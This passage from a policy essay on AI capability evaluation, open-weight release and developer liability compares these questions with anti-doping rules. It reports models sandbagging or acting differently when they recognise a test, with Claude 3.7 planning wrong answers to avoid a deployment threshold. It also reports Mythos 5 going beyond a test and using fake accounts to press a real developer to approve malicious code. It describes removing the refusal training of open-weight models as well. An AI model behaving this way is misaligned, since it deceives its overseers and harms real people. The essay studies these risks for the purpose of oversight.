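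OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own hosted model, o3. It had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it would presumably be below that level too.

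In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open model in the comparison. But on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish. Even the modified version did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

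The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, though within the margin of error, and never overtook o3. The researchers also tested models on simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps into a full attack. No model completed any of them without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

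The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

The design suits an irreversible decision because the evaluators tested what an attacker might make while the result could still stop the release. It has limits, most of which Wallace and colleagues state themselves. OpenAI was judging its own product. The evaluators' training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They also did not give the rival open models the same treatment, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier relative to those models than it was.

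Later tests can find more in an archived copy of a model, but if the weights are open, attackers can use the improved methods too. Someone in 2028 can apply that year's tools to a model released in 2025. Evaluators would therefore need to know before release what later methods will bring out, which even a better study in 2025 could not have established. They can leave a safety margin, but they would be guessing at its size.

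### How far open models trail, and how long their safeguards last

The amount that changed in the following year is one reason to think a guess might go wrong. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. Two government institutes that test AI models, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, examined it first. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The exercise differs from the ones OpenAI used, and the network had no active defenders. Still, open models had gone from failing at such tasks to sometimes completing one.

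Kimi K3 was nevertheless well behind the best hosted models, which on average got to step 28.5, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. Several groups have tried to measure this kind of gap in time, by asking how long ago the best closed model (one whose weights its developer keeps private) was at the level of today's best open one. The UK's AI Security Institute did so for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), assessed the same open model, GLM-5.2. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.2's successor on an index of cyber ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) instead measured general ability, counting the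 days since a public closed model first matched each open model's score.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on simulated networks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
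| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days on 3 December 2026 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by its own tests. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, but the two used different tests, so this does not show that the gap widened again. Either way, the gap is several months. Developers may also have had stronger private models earlier, in which case the gap to the true frontier is larger.

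These figures mean that even a fully successful ban on a hosted model may not keep its capability out of circulation for long. Suppose an authority finds that a leading hosted model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, and the developer switches it off the same day. If the pattern holds, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability about half a year after the hosted one first came out. An AI evaluator who took as long as the IOC did over the Athens shot put would be retesting a model whose abilities had long been available in free downloads. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which seems the most practical way to use it.

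The downloaded model will also be harder to guard. A hosted model's developer can monitor requests, filter them and ban users, but these measures all require control over access. An open model is protected mainly by its training to refuse, which AISI found that people with the weights can often reverse easily. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to talk it out of its safeguards better than other Chinese open models it had tested, but added that users who run the model on their own computers can get around the safeguards however strong they are. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this on OpenAI's own model, reducing its refusals of unsafe requests to almost none without making it less capable.

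Some recent models had weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the government tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude in competition with GLM-5.3, so their comparison deserves some caution. The government institutes' findings on other open models also suggest weak safeguards.

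According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks, while selected security partners had access in controlled conditions. This precaution meant that GLM-5.3 was in effect a hosted model for those two weeks, and Z.ai could still have cancelled the release.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act probably contains the closest legal equivalent to a sporting ban. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer, to comply with its existing obligations under the Act. If an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the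 model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to how companies settle investigations under EU competition law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to back these powers, including requests, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion.

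This is a real ban on a hosted model, at least within the EU, because the provider can cut off European customers and a fine of that size gives it a strong reason to do so.

In ordinary product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall brings back what customers already have. A provider of open weights can comply with a withdrawal by deleting its official files, no longer offering the model on its own servers and ceasing to publish improvements. Many businesses would then stop using the model, if only on legal advice. This might reduce *r* considerably, and the Commission would be right to try it.

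An open model can't be recalled the way a car can. A car maker knows how many cars it sold, registries list most of the owners, and a car returned to the garage is off the road. The provider of an open model doesn't know who has it, and even a cooperative user who sent the files back would still have them. Article 93 is also directed at providers, so it gives the Commission no power over a private person who has a copy, and a fine is a weaker threat to a provider with little business in Europe.

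The power to make commitments binding could be more useful here. If a provider under investigation was about to publish a stronger model, a binding promise to test that model first and keep it hosted until the results were known might prevent more harm than an order to recall its current one.

### The case for open weights

Publishing weights also has large benefits, so these difficulties do not settle whether developers should do it. Users can run an open model on their own machines without sending anyone their data, adapt it to their needs and pay only for computing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal. AISI adds that open weights make some kinds of safety research possible, including some of its own, and that a provider cannot change or retire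 a model that people already have. Users value this permanence, although it also prevents a recall from working.

Defenders of open weights also argue for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. If three downloadable models can already help with a task, a fourth adds little risk. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it published gpt-oss. The argument also applies to withdrawal, since taking down one of four equivalent models would barely hinder an attacker. In sport, by contrast, banning one doped runner is worthwhile even if three others go unpunished, because every clean runner who finished behind the banned one moves up a place.

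The argument is sound within limits, but its conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing an open model with the best hosted model understates the added risk, because monitoring and filters still limit what an attacker can do with the hosted model. Comparing it with the best open model avoids this mistake but can miss a gradual increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release being a clear jump.

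Scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, rose quickly in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 24%. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%, eight points above the best previous open model. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's own tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The last increase was large, but Moonshot could have called the added risk from its own release marginal, and the next developer to reach 60% will be able to do the same. A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent such increases from adding up indefinitely, as long as evaluators can say where the limit should be.

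Defenders of computer systems also gain from capable models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, trusted partners used a hosted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. So defenders can benefit without open weights if they are partners. Small hospitals and volunteer software projects usually are not, and an open model may be the best they can get. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release probably depends on how fast defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

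DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. That assessment was fair in August, but in October *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported a more worrying result for GLM-5.3. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before they send the update to users. Using about $1,000 worth of computing, GLM-5.3 worked out from such fixes how to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser. An attacker could have read files on a victim's computer just by getting the victim to load a web page.

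That experiment is also a good argument for publishing weights. Ament and colleagues did not need Z.ai's permission to run it, and anyone who doubts their result can repeat it on the same files as long as somebody keeps a copy. By contrast, after OpenAI replaced the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, outside researchers could study that version only if OpenAI let them.

Retesting therefore works best for models that nobody can withdraw. By the time Ament and colleagues published, GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months, and no authority could have recalled it. Browser makers could still respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which would protect them against every copy of the model, including copies nobody knows about.

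## How a developer can be unaware of what its model can do

About two months after GLM-5.3's release, the Firefox experiment revealed what the model could do, but not whether Z.ai had known. In sport, someone usually knows about the doping or could check, because a banned substance enters the athlete's body from outside and has a chemical structure that a laboratory can record and test for. Laboratories at first had no test for the designer steroid THG, but the chemist who made it knew what it was.

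A model can gain a dangerous capability without its developer knowing, because training adjusts the model's parameters to improve its performance on the training tasks and does not show what else it can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's capabilities before training it a "fun guessing game".

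### Capabilities nobody trained for

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. Without human help, the model can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, though Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do this. Anthropic's security researchers call these abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted on the personal blog harshitrathod.pages.dev, 2026).

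A programmer looking for a fault reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it goes wrong, writes a small program to check the guess, and tries again if the guess was wrong. An attacker does much the same. Training a model to repair software therefore teaches it much of how to attack software, whether or not the developer intends it.

Anthropic learned what the model could do before it gave anyone outside the company general access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. The company held a 24-hour review before it let staff use an early version widely, from 24 February. Its tests showed a large jump in hacking ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and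 join those components into a complete one. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get the model. AISI tested it independently and also found an improvement. AISI reports that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

A developer can therefore know about a capability that nobody trained for. But Anthropic first noticed the model's general strength, and a developer cannot tell from that which dangers to test for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Long tasks with network access had been hard to test in advance.

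Developers try to get earlier warning of a dangerous skill by testing for precursors, which are simpler skills they expect to appear first. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show that the simpler skill must come first, or that there will be enough time to test between the two. Another factor, such as a better training method, could produce both at once. Mythos Preview's gains were above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, and such a jump leaves less time for a warning.

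### What a low score shows

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different prompts or tools.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to illustrate how a model's abilities can go unnoticed. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill, the model at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies it with tools. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

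The general effect was already known by then. Davidson, Denain and colleagues had published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* in 2023, which Barnett and Thiergart cite as evidence that enhancements added after training can make a model as capable as much larger ones.

The number of attempts matters as well as the tools. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An evaluator who runs the test ten times will see no successes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An attacker who tries a hundred times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the failures don't expose the attack. Even a model that succeeded in 26% of attempts would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20. More runs would solve this part of the problem, but they can't show what the model would do with better tools.

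Better elicitation sometimes reveals little more. OpenAI's extra cybersecurity training for gpt-oss, for example, barely changed the model's scores. A low score can therefore be close to the model's actual ability or far below it, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

In 2026, developers of the strongest models also had trouble because some of their tests were too easy. Mythos Preview saturated Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and there were too few harder tests to measure its overall ability precisely. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model could automate research had saturated too. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the test has no harder questions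 to show what else the model can do.

A model may score higher in a later evaluation because the model has changed, not because the evaluator has become better at elicitation. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, about a month after the launch. The newer version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before. The earlier result may still have been accurate for the earlier version. Testing an archived copy helps to separate the two explanations, because if an unchanged model's score rises, the cause must be the method, or luck if there were few attempts. The case also shows that a developer's knowledge of its model can go out of date with the next update.

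To assess misuse by people, a developer needs to be better than attackers at getting its model to do harmful things, but it does not need to know the absolute limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, because evaluators can use a version without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task, while attackers have only the product with its safeguards. Evaluators lose most of that advantage if the model's weights are open or stolen. They also can't easily tell whether they are better than a hostile state, because its abilities are secret. If the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, there is no human attacker to compare against, and evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit.

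### Harmful uses that the tests do not cover

Evaluators cannot ask a model to release a pathogen or break into a working bank. According to *Declare and Justify*, they instead list the ways a model could cause harm, design a safer proxy task for each, and try to get the model to do these tasks. If it can't, they infer that it is unlikely to be dangerous.

That inference requires good elicitation and two assumptions that evaluators often leave unstated. One is that the list covers every way of causing harm that an attacker, or the model itself, might find. The other is that nobody can do the dangerous task without the skill that the proxy measures. If there is another route, failing the proxy proves little. In the Firefox attacks, for example, GLM-5.3 worked from published security fixes, so a test of whether it could discover unknown browser flaws would have missed this ability.

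A negative result is stronger evidence when the test was more likely to detect the capability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some capability, and a test then finds no sign of it. If the test would have detected the capability nine times in ten, the chance that the model has it falls to about 2%. If the test would have detected it half the time, the chance falls to 11%. If the test does not cover the relevant use at all, the chance is still 20%. An evaluator who mistakes this last kind of test for the first will report a 2% chance when the right figure is 20%.

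Drug-testing laboratories can check their own sensitivity by adding a known quantity of a steroid to clean urine and seeing whether the method finds it. The nearest equivalent for AI is to build a flawed model on purpose and see whether evaluators notice the flaw. This is worth doing, but it only measures how well they find flaws that someone thought of planting. Barnett and Thiergart also worry about flaws that nobody would think of. Their example is a language model also trained on genetic data that identifies a biological threat human experts have missed. Evaluators would not have that threat on their list, and they would not look for it in a later retest unless someone had thought of it in the meantime.

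Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would probably stop much of the work on advanced models. Just writing the assumptions down would take little effort, and it would leave a record of which dangers a developer had considered before release.

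### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test roughly as it will in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that this assumption may fail as models become better at working out their circumstances. A model might behave well only during tests, or it might do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

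Neither requires consciousness or an intention to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they tested each organism's replication rate. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during tests and quickly the rest of the time.

Language models can also infer what a test is for. In one case, Claude 3.7 received instructions stating that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. Its written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers to stay below the 50% threshold. Later in the reasoning, it described the situation as a test of honesty, and it submitted correct answers. The score was accurate, but the evaluator could not have relied on that.

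Kovařík and colleagues calculate how much can depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant is misaligned, which here means that it deliberately writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. A company gives it 1,000 test tasks and finds nothing wrong. A misaligned assistant would have only a 0.004% chance of passing them all (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so the chance that this one is misaligned falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise the tests and write secure code in all of them, it is as certain to pass as a safe one, and the chance that this one is misaligned is still 50% after 1,000 clean results.

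Athletes can change what they do when they expect a test, for example by stopping a drug in time for it to clear. Once a blood sample has been taken, though, its contents don't depend on whether anyone is testing it. A model produces new behaviour every time someone runs it, even after two years in an archive, so that behaviour can still depend on whether the model is being tested.

A frozen copy cannot have trained on later questions, but it may still recognise them as a test, which weakens one of the main advantages of archiving. The archive does give evaluators time to build more realistic tests, try them on the same model and examine its internal workings. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure whether the model recognised tests without saying so, and examined what happened when it suppressed the internal patterns associated with that awareness. Later researchers will probably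 have better methods for doing this.

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret good behaviour. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag challenge, with the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Both explanations fit the test results, but only improved training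 would make the newer models safer in use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from the company's models as of mid-July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and one of its main arguments was that the models probably could not do much harm covertly. The report's listed limitations include the possibilities that the models' covert abilities are stronger, and their awareness of evaluations more common, than the company believes.

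Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

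This doubt matters more than the agreement. If the methods would have given the same answer for a riskier model, the answer is weak evidence about this one. And if METR is confident mostly because the model's capabilities are limited, its confidence will shrink with each stronger model, even if nothing else gets worse.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts whether Anthropic would notice a problem, pointing to the intrusions that the company had overlooked in its own tests.

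METR (2026) had made a similar judgement in May about an earlier report, which claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. It agreed because of evidence that emerged only after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

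### What developers do know

Developers still know a good deal about their models. They test them for months, publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and sometimes share information with outsiders that they don't make public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Developers also sometimes release a model despite a warning, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

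"The developer didn't know" can therefore describe very different situations. Four states are worth separating:

| State | The developer's position at release | What could show this later |
|---|---|---|
| Knew | It had clear evidence of the capability | Test results and internal reports |
| Suspected | It had signs of the capability but no clear result | Testers' warnings; estimates close to a threshold |
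| Could have found out | It had not looked, or had not looked hard enough | Unread records; a workable test that it did not run |
| Could not have found out | No method of the time would have revealed the capability | Very little, since a later discovery depends on later methods |

Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview's hacking ability when it decided who could use the model, even though nobody had trained the model to hack. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for its most dangerous capabilities.

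One example of suspicion concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The company treats a large speed-up as a risk in itself, because models could then improve faster than people can check them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version describes a considerable speed-up that had not reached a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

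The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out most of the doubt. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that Anthropic knew its model was below the threshold, while someone who read the private one would have concluded that it suspected otherwise. People within a large company can also hold different views, as when testers are worried but the people who approve the release haven't heard about it or don't agree.

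Anthropic could have found out some things sooner. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, which it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic also already had the transcripts of its models' intrusions in its files. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed some of them because the company wanted to report quickly and relied on an AI agent. These cases concern safeguards and behaviour more than capabilities, but a developer can overlook a capability in the same way, by not running a test it could easily have run.

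It is hard to tell when a developer could not have found out about a capability. The first published test of GPT-4 Turbo's skill with buffer overflows put it at 5%, so a developer who relied on that figure would have had some excuse. But Project Naptime got a much higher result without retraining the model, and OpenAI, which knew the model better than anyone, could presumably have built something similar. A developer would have a stronger excuse if the capability appeared only with a technique invented after the model's release, though somebody could still argue that the developer should have invented it. Barnett and Thiergart note that there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have got the most out of a model, so there is no agreed point at which a developer can say that it has looked hard enough.

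Retesting an archived model can prove that it had a capability at release, but not which of the four states the developer was in. Under strict liability, a doping authority can establish a violation without showing what the athlete knew. An AI authority that wanted to treat a reckless developer differently from an unlucky one would need to keep, along with the model, the developer's pre-release test results, records of the tools, budget and assumptions behind them, and any warnings from staff.

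The developer would write most of those records itself. If an authority punished only developers who knew what their models could do, a developer could avoid punishment by running fewer tests, because it would then truly not know.

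## Whether an unaware developer should be held responsible

A rule that punished only developers who knew about a hazard would be more lenient than anti-doping, which holds athletes strictly liable. Under Article 2.1.1 of the 2027 Code, the authority has to prove only that a banned substance was in the athlete's sample, not that the athlete knew about it. For most substances, any reported quantity is enough.

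### How fault sets the length of a ban

WADA defines fault as any breach of duty or lack of care appropriate to the situation. Where the starting point is four years, the athlete has to argue the ban down:

| What the athlete can establish | Ban |
|---|---|
| Nothing that helps | 4 years |
| How the substance got in, and that taking it had nothing to do with sporting performance | 3 years |
| How it got in, and that the violation was not intentional | 2 years, or less if the athlete was not significantly at fault |
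| A contaminated source, and no significant fault | Anything from a reprimand to 2 years |
| How it got in, and no fault at all | None |

Where the starting point is two years, the authority has to prove intent to raise the ban to four.

Under Article 10.2.6, "intentional" covers both athletes who knew that they were breaking the rules and those who knew of a significant risk that they might be and "manifestly disregarded that risk". Many legal systems would call the second kind reckless. A developer that released a model despite clear warnings from its own testers could fall under a similar definition, even if it had no proof of the danger.

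Article 10.6.1.2, the rule on contaminated sources, allows leniency for athletes who took in a substance from a source they could not have foreseen. *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the previous Code offered this leniency only for contaminated products such as supplements, while the new one extends it to food, drink and physical contact. An athlete who blames a medicine or supplement must show that neither the label nor "a reasonable artificial intelligence or comparable search" would have revealed the substance. Athletes will therefore be expected to find out more as search tools improve.

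To escape a ban entirely under Article 10.5, athletes must show that they could not have known or suspected, even with "the exercise of utmost caution", that they had taken a banned substance. WADA gives the example of an athlete who is sabotaged by a competitor despite taking all due care. An athlete whose coach or spouse spiked their food would still be banned, although the ban may be shorter, because athletes are responsible for the people they trust with their food.

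Athletes who prove they were blameless still lose their result from the competition where they tested positive. The drug may have given them an advantage over the other competitors, who were not to blame either.

### The Sinner case

In March 2024, two urine samples from the Italian tennis player Jannik Sinner contained traces of clostebol, a banned steroid. The Independent Tribunal (2024) that heard his case accepted that the clostebol came from a spray for cuts, which his fitness coach had bought over the counter in Italy and taken to a tournament at Indian Wells, California. Sinner's physiotherapist cut a finger on a scalpel there and treated it with the spray every morning for nine days. On the same days he gave Sinner full-body massages without gloves. Sinner has a skin condition that can leave small cuts on his back and feet.

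Three scientific experts agreed that this could explain the traces, and nobody suggested that so little of the drug would have helped Sinner play. On the day of the cut, Sinner had asked the physiotherapist whether he had put anything on it. The physiotherapist truthfully said no; he started using the spray two days later.

The tribunal found that Sinner had committed two violations and bore no fault for either, so he received no ban. He did lose his results, prize money and ranking points from Indian Wells, as ITIA's *Independent tribunal rules no fault or negligence* reports. (The ITIA is the International Tennis Integrity Agency, which brought the case.)

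WADA appealed, and in February 2025 it settled for a three-month ban. According to theScore's *World No. 1 Sinner gets 3-month ban in settlement of doping case*, WADA accepted that Sinner had not meant to cheat, had gained no advantage and had not known about the exposure. It still held him responsible, because an athlete answers for the negligence of his entourage. The ITIA said that a three-month ban was possible only by agreement. Bird & Bird explain that, under the rules at the time, contamination through contact led to either no ban or a ban of 12 to 24 months. Under the 2027 Code, a panel could probably treat a case like this as involving a contaminated source and choose a ban of any length up to two years.

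Reasonable people can evidently disagree about what utmost caution requires. The Independent Tribunal compared Sinner with the tennis player Richard Gasquet, who took in cocaine by kissing a woman he had just met. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, the highest court for such disputes, found Gasquet not at fault. It was stricter with the skier Therese Johaug, whose doctor had wrongly assured her that a cream was safe. She had not checked the packaging, which carried a doping warning.

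In another case, about a show jumper's horse, the court held that a rider cannot hand over the duty of caution to a vet. The same rule is probably right for an AI developer that hires outside evaluators, since the developer is the closest equivalent to the responsible rider. A clean report from the evaluators would be evidence that the developer took care, but would not transfer the duty to them.

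### East German athletes

Sinner chose the people who treated him, which East German athletes could not do. Spitzer and Bley (2026), in *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport*, cite an estimate that the state doped up to 15,000 athletes, most of them minors, under a programme centralised in 1974. Officials called the drugs "supporting means" and passed them off as vitamins or protein, mixed them into food, or gave them out as chocolate and nasal sprays. Neither the athletes nor their parents gave informed consent, and officials threatened the education of anyone who refused. The officials knew the drugs could do permanent damage, and many former athletes are still ill.

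The programme ended more than a decade before the first Code took effect, but it is a useful test of the Code's rules. A 14-year-old who tested positive today after a coach handed out "vitamins" would still have committed a violation and would lose the result. WADA allows a panel to let such a young athlete off with a reprimand. The coach would face a ban of at least four years, or a life ban for most steroids. WADA says people who dope athletes deserve heavier penalties than the athletes. German prosecutors also concentrated on the people in charge. From 1998 they charged 67 people, and courts convicted 49, of whom 17 received suspended prison sentences.

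Strict liability would have held these athletes responsible for a violation even though they had the least knowledge and power. An AI developer chooses the training data, runs the tests and keeps the records, so its role is closer to that of the sports officials, and the model's role is closer to that of the child. Unlike the officials, who knew what the pills contained, a developer may not know what training has produced, but no one is better placed to find out.

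### Which of sport's reasons apply to developers

Sport can justify strict liability partly because the list of banned substances is public. An athlete who reads "clostebol" on a label can look it up. AI has no equivalent list. Developers publish their own thresholds, but applying a threshold such as meaningful help for novices in creating a biological threat requires judgement, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same model crosses it. An authority that wanted to impose strict liability would first have to say which capabilities count and how it would measure them. It would also have to exempt past releases when it added a capability, as WADA normally does for past use when it adds a substance. The rule would not cover dangers that nobody had thought of.

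Athletes also have considerable control over what enters their bodies. They can refuse a supplement, but a developer that wants a model to be good at repairing software cannot simply leave out the ability to attack it. The developer does have complete control over whether to release the model. This suggests that the violation should be releasing a model with a dangerous capability, not training one. A developer that found such a capability and did not release the model would then face no penalty.

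Consent is the reason from sport that is hardest to apply to AI developers. WADA describes anti-doping rules as conditions of taking part, like the rules of play, and separate from criminal and civil law. *Philosophical Perspectives on Doping Sanctions and Young Athletes* notes that people justify drug testing partly by the athletes' voluntary agreement, although parents and coaches make most decisions for young athletes. Developers have not agreed to anything comparable. A government could make accepting such rules a condition of a licence, or pass a law that binds developers whether or not they agree.

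But the people whom a dangerous model might harm have not consented either. A runner enters a race knowing that a rival might cheat, but a hospital patient has made no such choice. Ordinary law often imposes strict liability for this reason. In the United States, a company that blasts rock generally pays for damage to neighbours' houses even if it was careful, because the company, not the neighbours, chose to create the risk.

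A practical reason for strict liability is that it is hard to prove what somebody knew. This applies at least as strongly to developers as to athletes, because knowledge in a company may be spread across a tester's message, an unread log and a meeting without minutes.

### A simple model of the decision to test

A simple calculation can show how much a rule encourages testing. Suppose a developer gains G from releasing an AI model and thinks the model has a probability q of being hazardous. If it releases a hazardous model, it can expect a penalty P, which is larger than G. Before release, it can run a test that costs c and is always right, and it will not release a model that fails.

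Under strict liability, a developer that releases the model untested expects to end up with

**G − qP**

A developer that tests first pays c, and gains G only if the model turns out to be safe, so it expects

**(1 − q)G − c**

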